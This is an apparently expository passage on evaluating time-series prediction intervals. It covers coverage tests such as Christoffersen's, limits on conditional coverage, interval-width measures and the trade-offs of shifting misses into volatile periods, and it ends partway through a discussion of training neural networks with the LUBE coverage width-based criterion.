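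*Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) describes Bonferroni bands as having much higher coverage than intended, particularly when the intervals are correlated, as they are in a time series. The extra width may still be small. In 1,000 simulations for *JANET* (2024), with a coverage target of 80% over 24 steps, the Bonferroni bands had an average width of 10.26, compared with 10.20 and 10.44 for two versions of a method designed for dependent data. Allowing one miss per path reduced the latter two widths to 8.76 and 8.88.

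### A constant interval with correct average coverage

An interval can have the correct average coverage without using any information about current conditions. In the long run, the town's demand varies around 500 MW with a standard deviation of 16.7 MW, so a constant interval of 472.6 to 527.4 MW covers 90% of all hours. When demand is at its normal level, that interval covers the next hour's demand 99% of the time. When demand is 50 MW above normal, the next hour's demand is centred on 540 MW, and the interval covers it only 10% of the time. Demand is rarely that high, so these failures hardly affect the average. The autoregression's one-hour interval covers 90% of outcomes whatever the current demand, and is 40% narrower.

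Allen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 1,000 artificial cases. Each outcome was the sum of two independent standard normal numbers, and the ideal forecaster knew one of them. The ideal 90% intervals had a mean width of 3.29 and happened to cover 88% of outcomes. A constant interval 4.65 wide covered 91%, so anyone judging by coverage alone would have chosen it.

Another forecaster in the same simulation used the same number as the ideal forecaster but biased its forecasts up or down at random. Its intervals covered 89% of outcomes. When the bias is upward, 9% of outcomes should fall below the interval and 1% above it, and the reverse when it is downward. The upward and downward biases cancel out, so even counting misses separately on each side would not reveal them.

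### Christoffersen's tests

When Christoffersen published *Evaluating interval forecasts* (1998), most researchers working on interval forecasts tested only average coverage. He objected that this implicitly assumed noise of constant size, even where that was clearly false. If the noise varies but the intervals keep the same width, misses cluster in volatile periods. His tests check both how many misses there are and whether a miss is more likely after another miss.

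The rate test compares the nominal miss probability α with the observed rate π. For n₁ misses and n₀ covered outcomes, the statistic is

2[n₁ log(π/α) + n₀ log((1 − π)/(1 − α))].

The test statistic is zero when the observed and expected miss rates are equal. For accurate intervals and a long record, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a higher value counts as a failure at the usual 5% level. On short records, the test accepts a wide range of miss rates. Over 100 days, for example, 90% intervals pass with 5 to 16 misses.

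The independence test uses pairs of consecutive days. Let n₀₁ be the number of times a covered day came before a miss, n₁₁ the number of times one miss followed another, and so on. Let a be the miss rate after a covered day, b the miss rate after a miss, and π the miss rate over all the pairs. The statistic is

2[n₀₀ log((1 − a)/(1 − π)) + n₀₁ log(a/π) + n₁₀ log((1 − b)/(1 − π)) + n₁₁ log(b/π)],

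where a term with a count of zero is zero. The 5% limit is again 3.84.

Two hypothetical 100-day records of 90% intervals each have ten misses. In one, the misses are scattered, with no two adjacent, while in the other all ten fall on consecutive days. Neither record has a miss on its first or last day.

| | Scattered | In a row |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, then covered (n₀₀) | 79 | 88 |
| Covered, then missed (n₀₁) | 10 | 1 |
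| Missed, then covered (n₁₀) | 10 | 1 |
| Missed, then missed (n₁₁) | 0 | 9 |
| Miss rate after a covered day (a) | 11.2% | 1.1% |
| Miss rate after a miss (b) | 0% | 90% |
| Rate statistic | 0 | 0 |
| Independence statistic | 2.3 | 47.3 |

Both records have exactly the expected number of misses, so both pass the rate test. The scattered record also passes the independence test, while the other fails it by a wide margin. The joint test adds the two statistics and compares the sum with 5.99. Again, the scattered record passes and the other fails.

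The independence test detects only dependence between consecutive days. A miss on exactly every tenth day would also give a statistic of 2.3 and pass, even though the next miss is predictable. The test also assumes one-step-ahead forecasts. At longer horizons, overlap between forecasts causes misses to cluster even when the model is perfect, so a forecaster looking h steps ahead should split the forecasts into h series, each containing every h-th forecast, and test each series separately.

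Both tests often fail to detect bad intervals when misses are few. In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1998) studied the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. He simulated 250-day records in which volatility rose and fell and tested, among other models, a normal distribution with its variance fixed at the true long-run value, much like the constant interval for the town. The joint test rejected this model in only 25% of the simulations, and the rate test in 21%.

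More days make the tests better at detecting problems, but the expected number of misses matters more. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) simulated 572-day series in which a miss raised the chance of another the next day by 20 percentage points. The joint test detected this dependence in 84% of simulations when 5% of days were misses, but in only 43% when 1% were. The 3.84 and 5.99 limits are also approximate with so few misses. Wallis (2001) recast the tests as comparisons of counts in a table and considered exact small-sample distributions for them.

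Pooling series with different miss rates causes the opposite problem, making independent misses look clustered. If two series have independent misses at rates of 1% and 9%, their pooled rate is 5%, but the rate just after a miss is 8.2%, because most misses come from the worse series. This matters for *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026), in which the pooled test rejected independence for all but one set of hourly 95% intervals. The paper also uses a statistic that avoids the problem by comparing the order of misses only within each contract.

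Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, showed that Christoffersen's independence test is unsuitable when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it does within a trading day. They proposed a modified version and a regression-based test, which can check whether the hour of the day, or anything else known at the forecast origin, helps to predict a miss.

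Testing each hour separately also removes the daily cycle. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) did this for eight methods of forecasting electricity prices. At the 5% level, a perfect forecaster should pass in about 23 of the 24 hours. For 80% intervals, the best methods passed in 17 hours on the German intraday market and four on the Polish day-ahead market. No method passed in any hour on the German day-ahead market, which the paper links to the jump in price volatility from 2021. That market also had 2,377 days of data, compared with 778 for the others, so smaller faults were enough to fail the test.

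### Coverage of counts

Tests of the miss rate can reject perfect forecasts when the outcomes are counts. Suppose a shop sells an average of 0.5 spare parts a day, and sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events. The chance of selling none is 60.7%, of selling at most one 91.0%, and of selling at most two 98.6%. The 95% quantile is two, and the 90% equal-tailed interval runs from zero to two. Even if the forecaster knows the distribution exactly, this interval will cover sales on 98.6% of days, and no interval with whole-number bounds covers exactly 90%.

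*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) gives an example in which four different intervals qualify as the 80% equal-tailed interval. The outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the four intervals' coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. A forecaster who knows these probabilities and reports the interval from 0 to 2 will cover 90% of outcomes. After 60 days with the expected six misses, the rate statistic is 4.4 and the test rejects the forecasts, and more data makes rejection more certain.

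A test for coverage of at least 80% would let the perfect forecaster pass, but Brehmer and Gneiting point out that it would also pass intervals that are far too wide. They recommend comparing forecasts using a consistent scoring function such as the interval score, which remains valid for count data.

Allen and colleagues use a definition that still allows coverage to be checked. For the upper bound U, the probability of an outcome above U must be at most α/2, and the probability of an outcome at or above U must be at least α/2. In the shop, sales exceed two on 1.4% of days and are at least two on 9.0%. Here α/2 is 5%, which lies between those figures, so the interval passes. An interval from zero to three fails because sales reach three on only 1.4% of days.

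### What no method can guarantee

Prediction intervals can reach their target coverage on average and still miss for everyone in a particular group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor predicting how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if higher coverage for older patients made up the difference. Patients would prefer a coverage guarantee for people exactly like them, just as a grid operator would prefer one for tomorrow's exact conditions.

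No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. If a method uses a finite sample and guarantees conditional coverage of 1 − α for every distribution and almost every value of the inputs, its intervals have infinite expected width at almost every value of a continuous input. Vovk proved this result, as did Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues restate it.

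A continuous input almost never repeats. If tomorrow's forecast temperature is 31.4276 degrees, no past hour had exactly that forecast. Data from 31.4 degrees help only if demand behaves similarly at nearby temperatures, and a guarantee that holds for every distribution can't rely on that assumption. Without it, demand at 31.4276 degrees could take any value, so the interval has to include every possible value.

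A weaker guarantee is almost as hard to meet. Suppose the doctor wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however anyone defines the group. Intervals with average coverage of 99.5% would achieve this, because they miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every miss fell in one such group, they would miss at most 5% of that group. With normal errors, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions.

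Despite this result, forecasters can get approximate conditional coverage in large samples by assuming that the distribution changes smoothly with the inputs. They can also settle for average coverage, which the result does not restrict, or for coverage in a limited number of groups chosen in advance, such as the 24 hours of the day. Conformal prediction can guarantee these last two kinds of coverage if the order of the cases carries no information. Time series rarely meet that condition, so researchers have developed adaptive conformal methods.

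### Checking coverage in groups

Nobody can guarantee coverage in every circumstance, but a forecaster can measure it in the ones that matter, usually by sorting past forecasts into groups and calculating PICP for each. Grouping by season showed that the mortality model's coverage was low in winter, which was not apparent from the figure for the whole year. Grouping by recent volatility, such as the average size of the previous day's errors, shows whether the intervals widen enough in unsettled periods.

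A forecaster can also group the intervals by width, as two papers cited by Allen and colleagues propose. If the widest third of a set of 90% intervals covers 80% of outcomes and the narrowest third covers 98%, the widths don't vary enough. But this check can't reveal a problem with a constant interval, because all its forecasts fall in one group. The town's constant interval would fail only if the forecaster grouped the hours by something else, such as the current level of demand.

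The groups must depend only on information available at the forecast origin. Even a perfect forecaster's intervals will have low coverage on days selected because demand turned out to be extreme, since outcomes are often extreme because of noise that no one could predict. In the simulation by Allen and colleagues, the ideal 90% intervals should cover only 58% of outcomes equal to 3.

Coverage estimates from small groups are also imprecise. If a forecaster splits 500 cases evenly among 24 hours, each hour has about 21 cases, and the margin of error on the measured coverage of a 95% interval is roughly ±9 points. A year of hourly forecasts gives 365 cases per hour and a margin of ±2.2 points if the misses are independent from day to day. Even then, about one of the 24 hours should fall outside that margin by chance. A Bonferroni correction for the 24 checks widens the margin to ±3.5 points,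 and an hour outside it probably has a real fault in its intervals.

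## Width, and what is given up to reduce it

Forecasters usually judge how narrow their intervals are by the mean width,

MPIW = (1/n) Σ (Uᵢ − Lᵢ),

which has the same units as the series. For the town's one-hour forecasts at 90% nominal coverage, it is 32.9 MW. The outcomes don't appear in the formula, so the forecaster can calculate it before any of them are known.

Interval widths in megawatts can't be compared directly with widths in degrees or hospital admissions, so many researchers divide the mean width by R, the range of the observed values. They call the result PINAW (prediction interval normalised average width) or NMPIW, the name that Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) use in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*. Both *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) and *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) use this measure to make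 widths comparable across datasets.

Dividing by the range does this poorly, because the range depends on only the highest and lowest observations. Suppose the town's demand stays between 450 and 550 MW for a month. The range is 100 MW, so the one-hour intervals have a normalised width of 33%. If a fault then cuts demand to 350 MW for one hour, the range doubles and the normalised width falls to 16%, although the intervals are as wide as before. The range also tends to grow with the length of the record. For independent normal data, a constant 90% interval has a normalised width of about 66% on 100 observations and 43% on 10,000. Dividing by the range does not distort comparisons between methods on the same data, since R is the same for all.

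*Uncertainty Characteristics Curves* (Navrátil, Elder and colleagues, 2021) instead compares each set of intervals with a constant-width band around the same point forecasts, scaled to miss the same share of outcomes. In its example, two models' intervals each miss 5% of outcomes. The first model's intervals have a mean width of 1.4, against 2.2 for their constant band, a gain of 36%. The second model's intervals have a mean width of 2.6, against 1.7 for their band, so varying the width made them 53% wider on average. In a long record, one outlier hardly affects this comparison. But the gain shows only whether varying the width helped. The town's noise has a constant size, so even perfect intervals would have a gain of zero.

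### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed weighing width against coverage by maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring narrower forecasts among those that are calibrated. They tested three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The persistence method added its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed. The second method was an autoregression, and the third was a regime-switching model that also used measurements from nearby weather towers.

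| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width at 50% (m/s) | Mean width at 90% (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 |
| Autoregression | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 |

The methods have similar coverage at the 90% level, but the regime-switching model's intervals are 19% narrower than the autoregression's. They are narrower partly because they cover two percentage points fewer outcomes. With normal errors, that drop in coverage would narrow the intervals by about 6%, so most of the difference probably comes from better forecasts.

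The mean width also doesn't show how much the widths vary. Gneiting and colleagues recommend plotting the distribution of widths whenever the size of the noise changes over time. More variation isn't necessarily better, though. The persistence intervals varied the most in width, and at the 90% level they were also the widest on average.

Applied strictly, the rule ranks intervals with 89.9% coverage below any that reach 90%, however wide, and can't rank two methods that both fall short. It would place the regime-switching model, at 88.4%, below the autoregression. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, derived the rule from a game in which an adversary can impose an unlimited penalty for any shortfall in coverage. They consider that penalty unreasonably harsh. A less rigid comparison has to account for how much width an extra percentage point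 of coverage is worth.

### The price of extra coverage

If the errors are normally distributed, raising coverage from 90% to 95% widens an interval by 19%, and raising it from 95% to 99% widens the interval by a further 31%. The table shows how width increases with coverage for the town's one-hour forecasts, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 MW. The last column is a rate, because no finite interval reaches 100%.

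| Coverage | Width (standard deviations) | Width (MW) | Price of coverage (MW per percentage point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 13.5 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 2.56 | 25.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 3.29 | 32.9 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 3.92 | 39.2 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 5.15 | 51.5 | 6.9 |

The extra width needed to raise coverage depends on the density f at the bounds. Moving the upper bound U out by a small distance δ adds f(U)δ to coverage, so width grows by 1/f(U) per unit of coverage. The same holds for the lower bound. At 90% coverage, the density at the town's bounds is 0.0103 per megawatt, so width grows by 1/0.0103 = 97 MW per unit of coverage, or about 1 MW per percentage point. In a distribution with a single peak, the density falls as the bounds move outwards, so each further percentage point requires more width.

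Width rises faster with coverage when the tails are heavy. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, going from 90% to 95% coverage widens the interval by 35%, and going from 95% to 99% widens it by another 84%. Small shortfalls in coverage can therefore make intervals look much sharper than they should be. Askanazi and colleagues calculate that even with normal errors, dropping from 95% to 94% coverage narrows the interval by about 4%.

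To compare methods whose coverage differs, Navrátil and colleagues multiply all of a method's margins by a common factor, vary the factor and plot the miss rate against the mean width. Two methods can then be compared at the same miss rate. If their curves cross, the better method depends on how often a user can accept a miss. If the user can assign weights to width and misses, the best factor is the one that minimizes their weighted sum. However, the comparison uses the outcomes to choose the factor, so it shows how well the intervals could have performed with perfect scaling.

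### Equal-tailed, shortest and modal intervals

For a given distribution and nominal coverage, the width also depends on where the forecaster puts the bounds. An equal-tailed interval leaves probability α/2 on each side. The shortest interval is the narrowest that contains at least 1 − α of the probability. A modal interval has a fixed width and is placed to cover as much probability as possible. For example, if the town can handle a range of only 30 MW, the modal interval for the next hour is the forecast plus or minus 15 MW, which covers 87% of outcomes.

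The equal-tailed and shortest intervals are the same if the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, but differ when it is skewed. Brehmer and Gneiting also show that a modal interval with the same width as the shortest interval is a shortest interval.

Suppose the lengths of power cuts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so the density at y hours is e⁻ʸ. The 90% equal-tailed interval runs from −log 0.95 to −log 0.05, or 0.05 to 3.00 hours. The density is 0.95 at the lower bound and 0.05 at the upper, so sliding the interval down slightly adds about 19 times as much probability at the bottom as it removes at the top. The forecaster can then lower the upper bound further and still cover 90%. The interval is shortest when the lower bound reaches zero and the upper bound is −log 0.1, or 2.30 hours, which makes it about 22% narrower than the equal-tailed interval.

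If both bounds can move freely, the shortest interval for a smooth distribution with a single peak has the same density at each bound. If the densities differed, sliding the interval towards the bound with the higher density would add coverage without adding width. In the power-cut example, the lower bound can't go below zero, so the two densities remain unequal.

The shortest interval's misses are all above its upper bound. If a hospital buys batteries that last as long as the upper bound, they run out in 10% of power cuts with the shortest interval and 5% with the equal-tailed one. Moving the lower bound to zero doesn't help the hospital.

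The shortest interval also depends on the scale of measurement. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 0 to 2.30 hours is infinitely wide, so the shortest interval on that scale starts above zero. Equal-tailed intervals don't have this problem, because an increasing transformation maps each quantile to the same quantile on the new scale. If the distribution has two peaks, as when a wind farm is usually either idle or at full output, the narrowest 90% region may be two separate ranges. Any single interval that includes both must also include the unlikely values between them.

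Askanazi and colleagues think intervals based on quantiles remain dominant mainly because forecasters can score them properly. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that no consistent scoring function exists for the shortest interval for broad classes of distributions. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2020) proved this independently in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*.

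### Moving misses to volatile periods

A forecaster who needs only average coverage can also reduce mean width by covering fewer outcomes when extra coverage would add a lot of width and more when it would add little. This matters for LUBE because its loss combines average coverage with average width.

Suppose a series is calm half the time, with normal errors whose standard deviation is 1, and volatile the other half, with a standard deviation of 3. Intervals with 90% coverage in both regimes have widths of 3.29 and 9.87, a mean of 6.58. The density at the bounds is 0.103 in calm periods and 0.034 in volatile ones, so an extra percentage point of coverage widens the interval by about 0.10 in calm periods and 0.29 in volatile ones. Lowering coverage by a point in volatile periods and raising it by a point in calm ones therefore reduces the mean width and leaves average coverage unchanged.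 Further shifts keep reducing the mean width until an extra point of coverage adds the same width in both regimes.

In general, let f(y | x) be the density of the outcome in circumstances x. The forecaster minimises

E[U(x) − L(x)] − μ P(L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x)),

where μ is a price for coverage, chosen so that average coverage is 1 − α. Raising U(x) slightly changes this by 1 − μf(U(x) | x) per unit, in proportion to how often x occurs. At the minimum that change is zero, and so is the corresponding change for the lower bound. Therefore

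f(L(x) | x) = f(U(x) | x) = 1/μ

in all circumstances where the best interval isn't empty.

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2022), in *Prediction intervals with controlled length in the heteroscedastic Gaussian regression*, solve the mirror image of this problem, minimising the miss rate for a given mean width. The best interval again contains every value whose density exceeds one common threshold λ. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, it extends

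σ√(2 log(1/(√(2π)λσ)))

on either side of the forecast. *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026) reaches a similar result for intervals around unknown parameters: a single threshold gives the shortest average length for a required average coverage, while conditional coverage needs a threshold that varies with the circumstances.

In the two-regime example, let a and b be the margins in calm and volatile periods, measured in standard deviations. Equal densities require a² = b² + 2 log 3. With average coverage of 90%, this gives a = 2.04 and b = 1.41.

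| | Calm | Volatile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width with 90% coverage in each regime | 3.29 | 9.87 | 6.58 |
| Width with the lowest possible mean | 4.09 | 8.45 | 6.27 |
| Coverage with the lowest possible mean | 96% | 84% | 90% |

The mean width falls by about 5%. If the standard deviations were 1 and 10, it would fall by 13%, with coverage of 99% and 81% respectively.

The threshold density in the two-regime example is 0.049. Suppose the series also has a few very volatile hours, too rare to affect that threshold. As the standard deviation in those hours rises, the margin grows until both equal 4.9, where coverage is 68%. Beyond that, the interval narrows as the standard deviation rises. Once the standard deviation exceeds 8.1, even the peak of the distribution is below the threshold and the interval is empty. Askanazi and colleagues describe the same effect as Casella's paradox. If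 volatility is high enough, an empty interval minimises a loss that has a fixed penalty per unit of width.

The rule of Gneiting and colleagues needs a strict kind of calibration for the same reason. They conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecasts are the ideal ones, but showed that this fails when calibration has to hold only on average. For two equally common situations with true standard deviations of 4 and 1, one of their constructions gives forecasts with standard deviations of about 3.2 and 1.6. Outcomes still fall below each forecast quantile with the right probability on average, and the two variances sum to 12.5 instead of 17. As in the two-regime example, the forecasts are too narrow when the noise is large and too wide when it is small.

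### Who bears the misses

The 5% reduction in width harms people who rely on the intervals in volatile periods. The miss rate in those periods rises from 10% to 16%, and their share of all misses rises from half to about 80%. The misses are also larger there. Over the whole series, the average distance by which an outcome falls outside its interval rises by 38%, counting covered outcomes as zero.

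A grid operator could lose money by accepting this trade. Suppose it sets upward reserves at the upper bound and a shortage costs $1,000 per megawatt-hour, as in Westendorf's example. With the narrower intervals, demand exceeds the upper bound in 2% of calm hours and 8% of volatile ones. One more megawatt of reserve would therefore save an expected $20 in a calm hour and $80 in a volatile hour. If reserves cost the same in both, the operator should move some from calm hours to volatile ones, whereas minimising the mean width moved them the other way.

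Accepting more misses in exchange for narrower intervals makes sense if every miss is equally harmful, regardless of its size or timing, and every added unit of width is equally undesirable. A company making thousands of small, unrelated forecasts might be close to that situation. But most users of a single series want an interval mainly because of large errors in volatile periods.

Xie, Barber and Candès (2024), in *Boosted Conformal Prediction Intervals*, warn about this effect before presenting a method that adjusts intervals to reduce their mean width. On three datasets from a US survey of medical expenditure, the method narrowed 90% intervals by 12% to 19%. Some of the reduction may come from better-fitted bounds, but any that comes from shifting coverage leaves less coverage for the people whose outcomes are hardest to predict. Xie and colleagues also suggest using the method to reduce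 uncertainty for chosen groups, and acknowledge that uncertainty would increase for others. *Conformal Thresholded Intervals for Efficient Regression* (2024) presents the shift as an advantage and attributes its gain in efficiency to "deprioritizing" cases with wide, uncertain ranges.

A researcher who compared the example's two sets of intervals only on average coverage and mean width would choose the narrower set. Grouping the intervals by width would show that the wide ones cover 84% of outcomes and the narrow ones 96%.

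A forecaster can avoid the shift by choosing the density threshold separately for each set of circumstances. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) does this by estimating which outcomes are most likely, then selecting a level in each case that should give coverage of 1 − α. If the estimated ranking of outcomes is wrong, the region has the wrong shape and may be wider than necessary, but its coverage is no less accurate. In the two-regime example, this would restore 90% coverage in both regimes and return the mean width to 6.58.

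## How lower-upper bound estimation trains a network to output the interval

A forecaster who knows the distribution of outcomes can calculate the intervals with the lowest mean width for a given average coverage. With a real series, the forecaster has only past inputs and outcomes. Lower-upper bound estimation (LUBE) trains a neural network to find narrow intervals from those data without first estimating the distribution.

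*Lower upper bound estimation method for construction of neural network-based prediction intervals* (Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2011) proposed lower-upper bound estimation (LUBE) because existing methods, such as the delta method and the bootstrap, made restrictive assumptions about the data or needed a lot of computing. LUBE needs one network, which outputs both bounds in a single run.

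### Two outputs from one hidden layer

The network takes inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, such as recent demand and the time of day. Each unit in the hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a non-linear function, such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1:

hⱼ = tanh(bⱼ + Σ aⱼᵢxᵢ).

The last layer forms two weighted sums of the hidden units:

L = c + Σ vⱼhⱼ

U = d + Σ wⱼhⱼ.

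Training adjusts all the coefficients a, b, c, d, v and w. Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* that both bounds use the same hidden units, so they differ only in the coefficients of the last layer. The width is (d − c) + Σ (wⱼ − vⱼ)hⱼ, which can vary with the inputs. The interval can also be lopsided, because the network has no central forecast from which to measure equal margins.

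These networks are small. One with five inputs and eight hidden units has 66 coefficients, with 5 × 8 + 8 = 48 in the hidden layer and 2 × 8 + 2 = 18 in the last layer.

The training data contain the demand in each past hour but not the correct bounds for it, so squared error can't train the two outputs. Quantile regression solves this problem with the pinball loss, which penalizes each outcome separately. LUBE instead uses a loss that depends on the coverage and mean width of the whole set of intervals.

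### The coverage width-based criterion

The original LUBE loss is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC):

CWC = PINAW × (1 + γe^(η(1 − α − PICP))).

PINAW is the normalised mean width, PICP is the empirical coverage and 1 − α is the nominal coverage. The switch γ is 1 if PICP is below the nominal coverage and 0 otherwise. The constant η controls how fast the penalty grows as coverage falls, and Kabir and colleagues give its value as 50.

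Suppose the nominal coverage is 90% and the normalised width is 0.30. If the intervals cover at least 90% of outcomes, the penalty is zero and the loss equals the width, 0.30. Just below 90%, the exponent is close to 0 and the exponential is close to 1, so the loss is about 0.30 × (1 + 1) = 0.60. At 88%, the exponent is 50 × 0.02 = 1, so the loss is 0.30 × (1 + 2.718) = 1.12. At 80%, the loss is 44.8.

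Because the loss jumps at 90% coverage, a single outcome can double it. With 500 training examples, a network that covers 450 meets the target. If it covers 449, its loss rises from 0.30 to 0.63, which is worse than the 0.60 of a network that covers 450 with intervals twice as wide. But the standard error of PICP on 500 independent examples is 1.3 percentage points, so a difference of one outcome is almost no evidence of which network has better coverage.

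Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, write the loss without the switch, as

PINAW × (1 + e^(η max(0, 1 − α − PICP))).

In this version, the loss is 0.60 both at the target and just below it, so the jump disappears. The loss at 88% is still 1.12.

In either version, the penalty for a shortfall is so large that a network can't improve its score by giving up a little coverage for slightly narrower intervals. Among networks that meet the target, the one with the narrowest intervals scores best. With plenty of data and a perfect search that excluded intervals of zero width, LUBE would therefore find the intervals with the lowest mean width for 90% average coverage. In the two-regime example, those intervals cover 96% of calm outcomes and 84% of volatile ones, because the CWC doesn't require 90% coverage in each regime. Statisticians have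 also objected that the CWC can reward bad forecasts when researchers use it to compare methods.

### Why a count gives gradient descent no slope

PICP is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, so a tiny shift of a bound usually leaves it unchanged, which means its slope is zero there. It changes only by jumping, when a bound crosses an outcome.

The mean width, however, has a slope everywhere. Gradient descent on the CWC would therefore narrow the intervals to reduce the loss without accounting for the drop in coverage. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ten data points, using a related loss and a network with one trainable weight. The best upper bound was 0.9, but gradient descent lowered the bound at every step, even after it had fallen below 0.9.

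The 2011 paper described the LUBE loss as "nonlinear, complex, and non-differentiable" and ruled out gradient descent. Pearce and colleagues, who quote this passage, note that later LUBE researchers repeated the claim without challenging it. They agree only in part, because most standard losses are nonlinear and software can differentiate complex ones automatically. The only real obstacle is the count of points inside the interval, which their own quality-driven loss replaces with a smooth approximation.

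### Simulated annealing

Khosravi and colleagues used simulated annealing, a random search that needs only the value of the loss. It takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. Applied to LUBE, it works as follows:

1. Give the network random coefficients, run it on all the training examples and calculate the CWC.
2. Make a small random change to the coefficients and calculate the CWC again.
3. Keep the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
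4. After a set number of trials, lower the temperature, for example by multiplying it by 0.9, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the temperature is very low or the loss has stopped improving, and use the best coefficients found.

Accepting some changes for the worse lets the search leave a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Suppose the current network meets the 90% target with a loss of 0.30, and a random change takes it just below the target, where the loss is 0.60. At a temperature of 1, the computer accepts the change with probability e^(−0.3), or 74%. After 22 rounds of cooling, each of which multiplies the temperature by 0.9, the temperature is about 0.1 and the probability is 5%. A change that lowers coverage to 88% has a 44% chance of being accepted at the higher temperature and a 0.03% chance at the lower one.

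Until coverage gets close to the 90% target, however, the search accepts almost only improvements, whatever the temperature within the ordinary range. For example, a random starting network might cover 20% of outcomes with a normalised width of 0.30, which gives a loss of about 5 × 10¹⁴. If a change then uncovers one more outcome in 500, the loss rises by about 10%, or 5 × 10¹³, and the search has effectively no chance of accepting that change at any ordinary temperature.

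Each trial runs the network on every training example to test just one random direction. That is manageable with 66 coefficients, but with millions, hardly any random direction is good. Gradient descent instead calculates a useful direction for all the coefficients in a single pass.

### The first tests and failed training runs

Khosravi and colleagues tested LUBE on ten benchmark regression problems, in which a model predicts an output from inputs that need not be in time order. They compared it with three traditional ways of building intervals and concluded that LUBE was simpler, faster and more reliable. It is faster because a trained network gives both bounds without matrix calculations or resampling. The evidence on interval quality depends more on the measure used, because ranking methods by the CWC favours the one that trained on it.

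Khosravi, Nahavandi and Creighton (2013) then applied LUBE and the bootstrap to a time series, the output of wind farms, in *Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm power generation forecasts*.

In later work from the same group, Kabir and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Khosravi and co-workers that about one training run in 12 with the original loss does not converge. They add that 5.2% of the networks that do converge give intervals that are much too wide or too narrow. Together, these figures imply that about 13% of runs produce no usable intervals. A simple remedy is to repeat the training from several random starts. If failures are independent, the chance that four starts all fail is about 0.03%.

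### Zero width and crossed bounds

Because the CWC multiplies the width by the penalty, it is zero when every interval has zero width, whatever the coverage. Intervals of positive width always give a higher CWC, so the best possible solution is a set of useless intervals.

In practice, this gives a lower loss than a good network only if the interval is extremely narrow. When coverage is zero and the target is 90%, the width is multiplied by 1 + e^(50 × 0.9) = 1 + e⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹. To beat a good network with a loss of 0.30, the normalised width has to be below 0.30 / (3.5 × 10¹⁹), or about 9 × 10⁻²¹. For a series with a range of 100 MW, that is less than a trillionth of a watt. Double-precision arithmetic can't represent two different numbers near 0.5 that are so close together, so bounds near 0.5 would have to be exactly equal.

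A search that starts from reasonable intervals is unlikely to get there by gradual shrinking. With normal errors, narrowing the intervals from 0.30 raises the loss to a peak of about 6 × 10¹⁶ at 2% coverage. Narrowing reduces the loss only past that peak.

Pearce and colleagues nevertheless found that their networks "occasionally" collapsed to zero-width intervals, and Kabir and colleagues write that optimisation at zero width "happens frequently" with the original loss. One likely reason is that some searches start on the wrong side of the peak. Random coefficients can put all the intervals so far from the data that small changes leave coverage at zero. The loss is then 3.5 × 10¹⁹ times the width, so every reduction in width greatly lowers the loss. Kabir and colleagues used a different loss that failed a few times, and they suspect this happened because coverage stayed at zero for the first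 thousand iterations.

A smaller η also makes collapse easier. With η = 10, the intervals must shrink to about a ten-thousandth of their original width before collapse lowers the loss, but with η = 5, a little over 1% is narrow enough.

The loss can also be low because the bounds cross. The network's two outputs are separate sums, and nothing in the formulas keeps U above L. If the lower bound is 0.51 and the upper bound is 0.50 in every case, the mean width is −0.01, the coverage is zero and the CWC is about −3.5 × 10¹⁷. The CWC falls without limit as the bounds cross further, so the forecaster has to rule out crossing.

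If the program replaces each negative width with zero, any network whose bounds cross in every case gets a perfect loss of zero, and a random search can easily find such a network. The two remedies for crossed quantiles, sorting the outputs or having the network output a lower bound and a positive width, both avoid this, but neither removes the solution with exactly zero width.

### The additive and continuous forms

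Khosravi and co-workers later replaced the multiplication with an addition:

CWC = PINAW + γe^(η(1 − α − PICP)).

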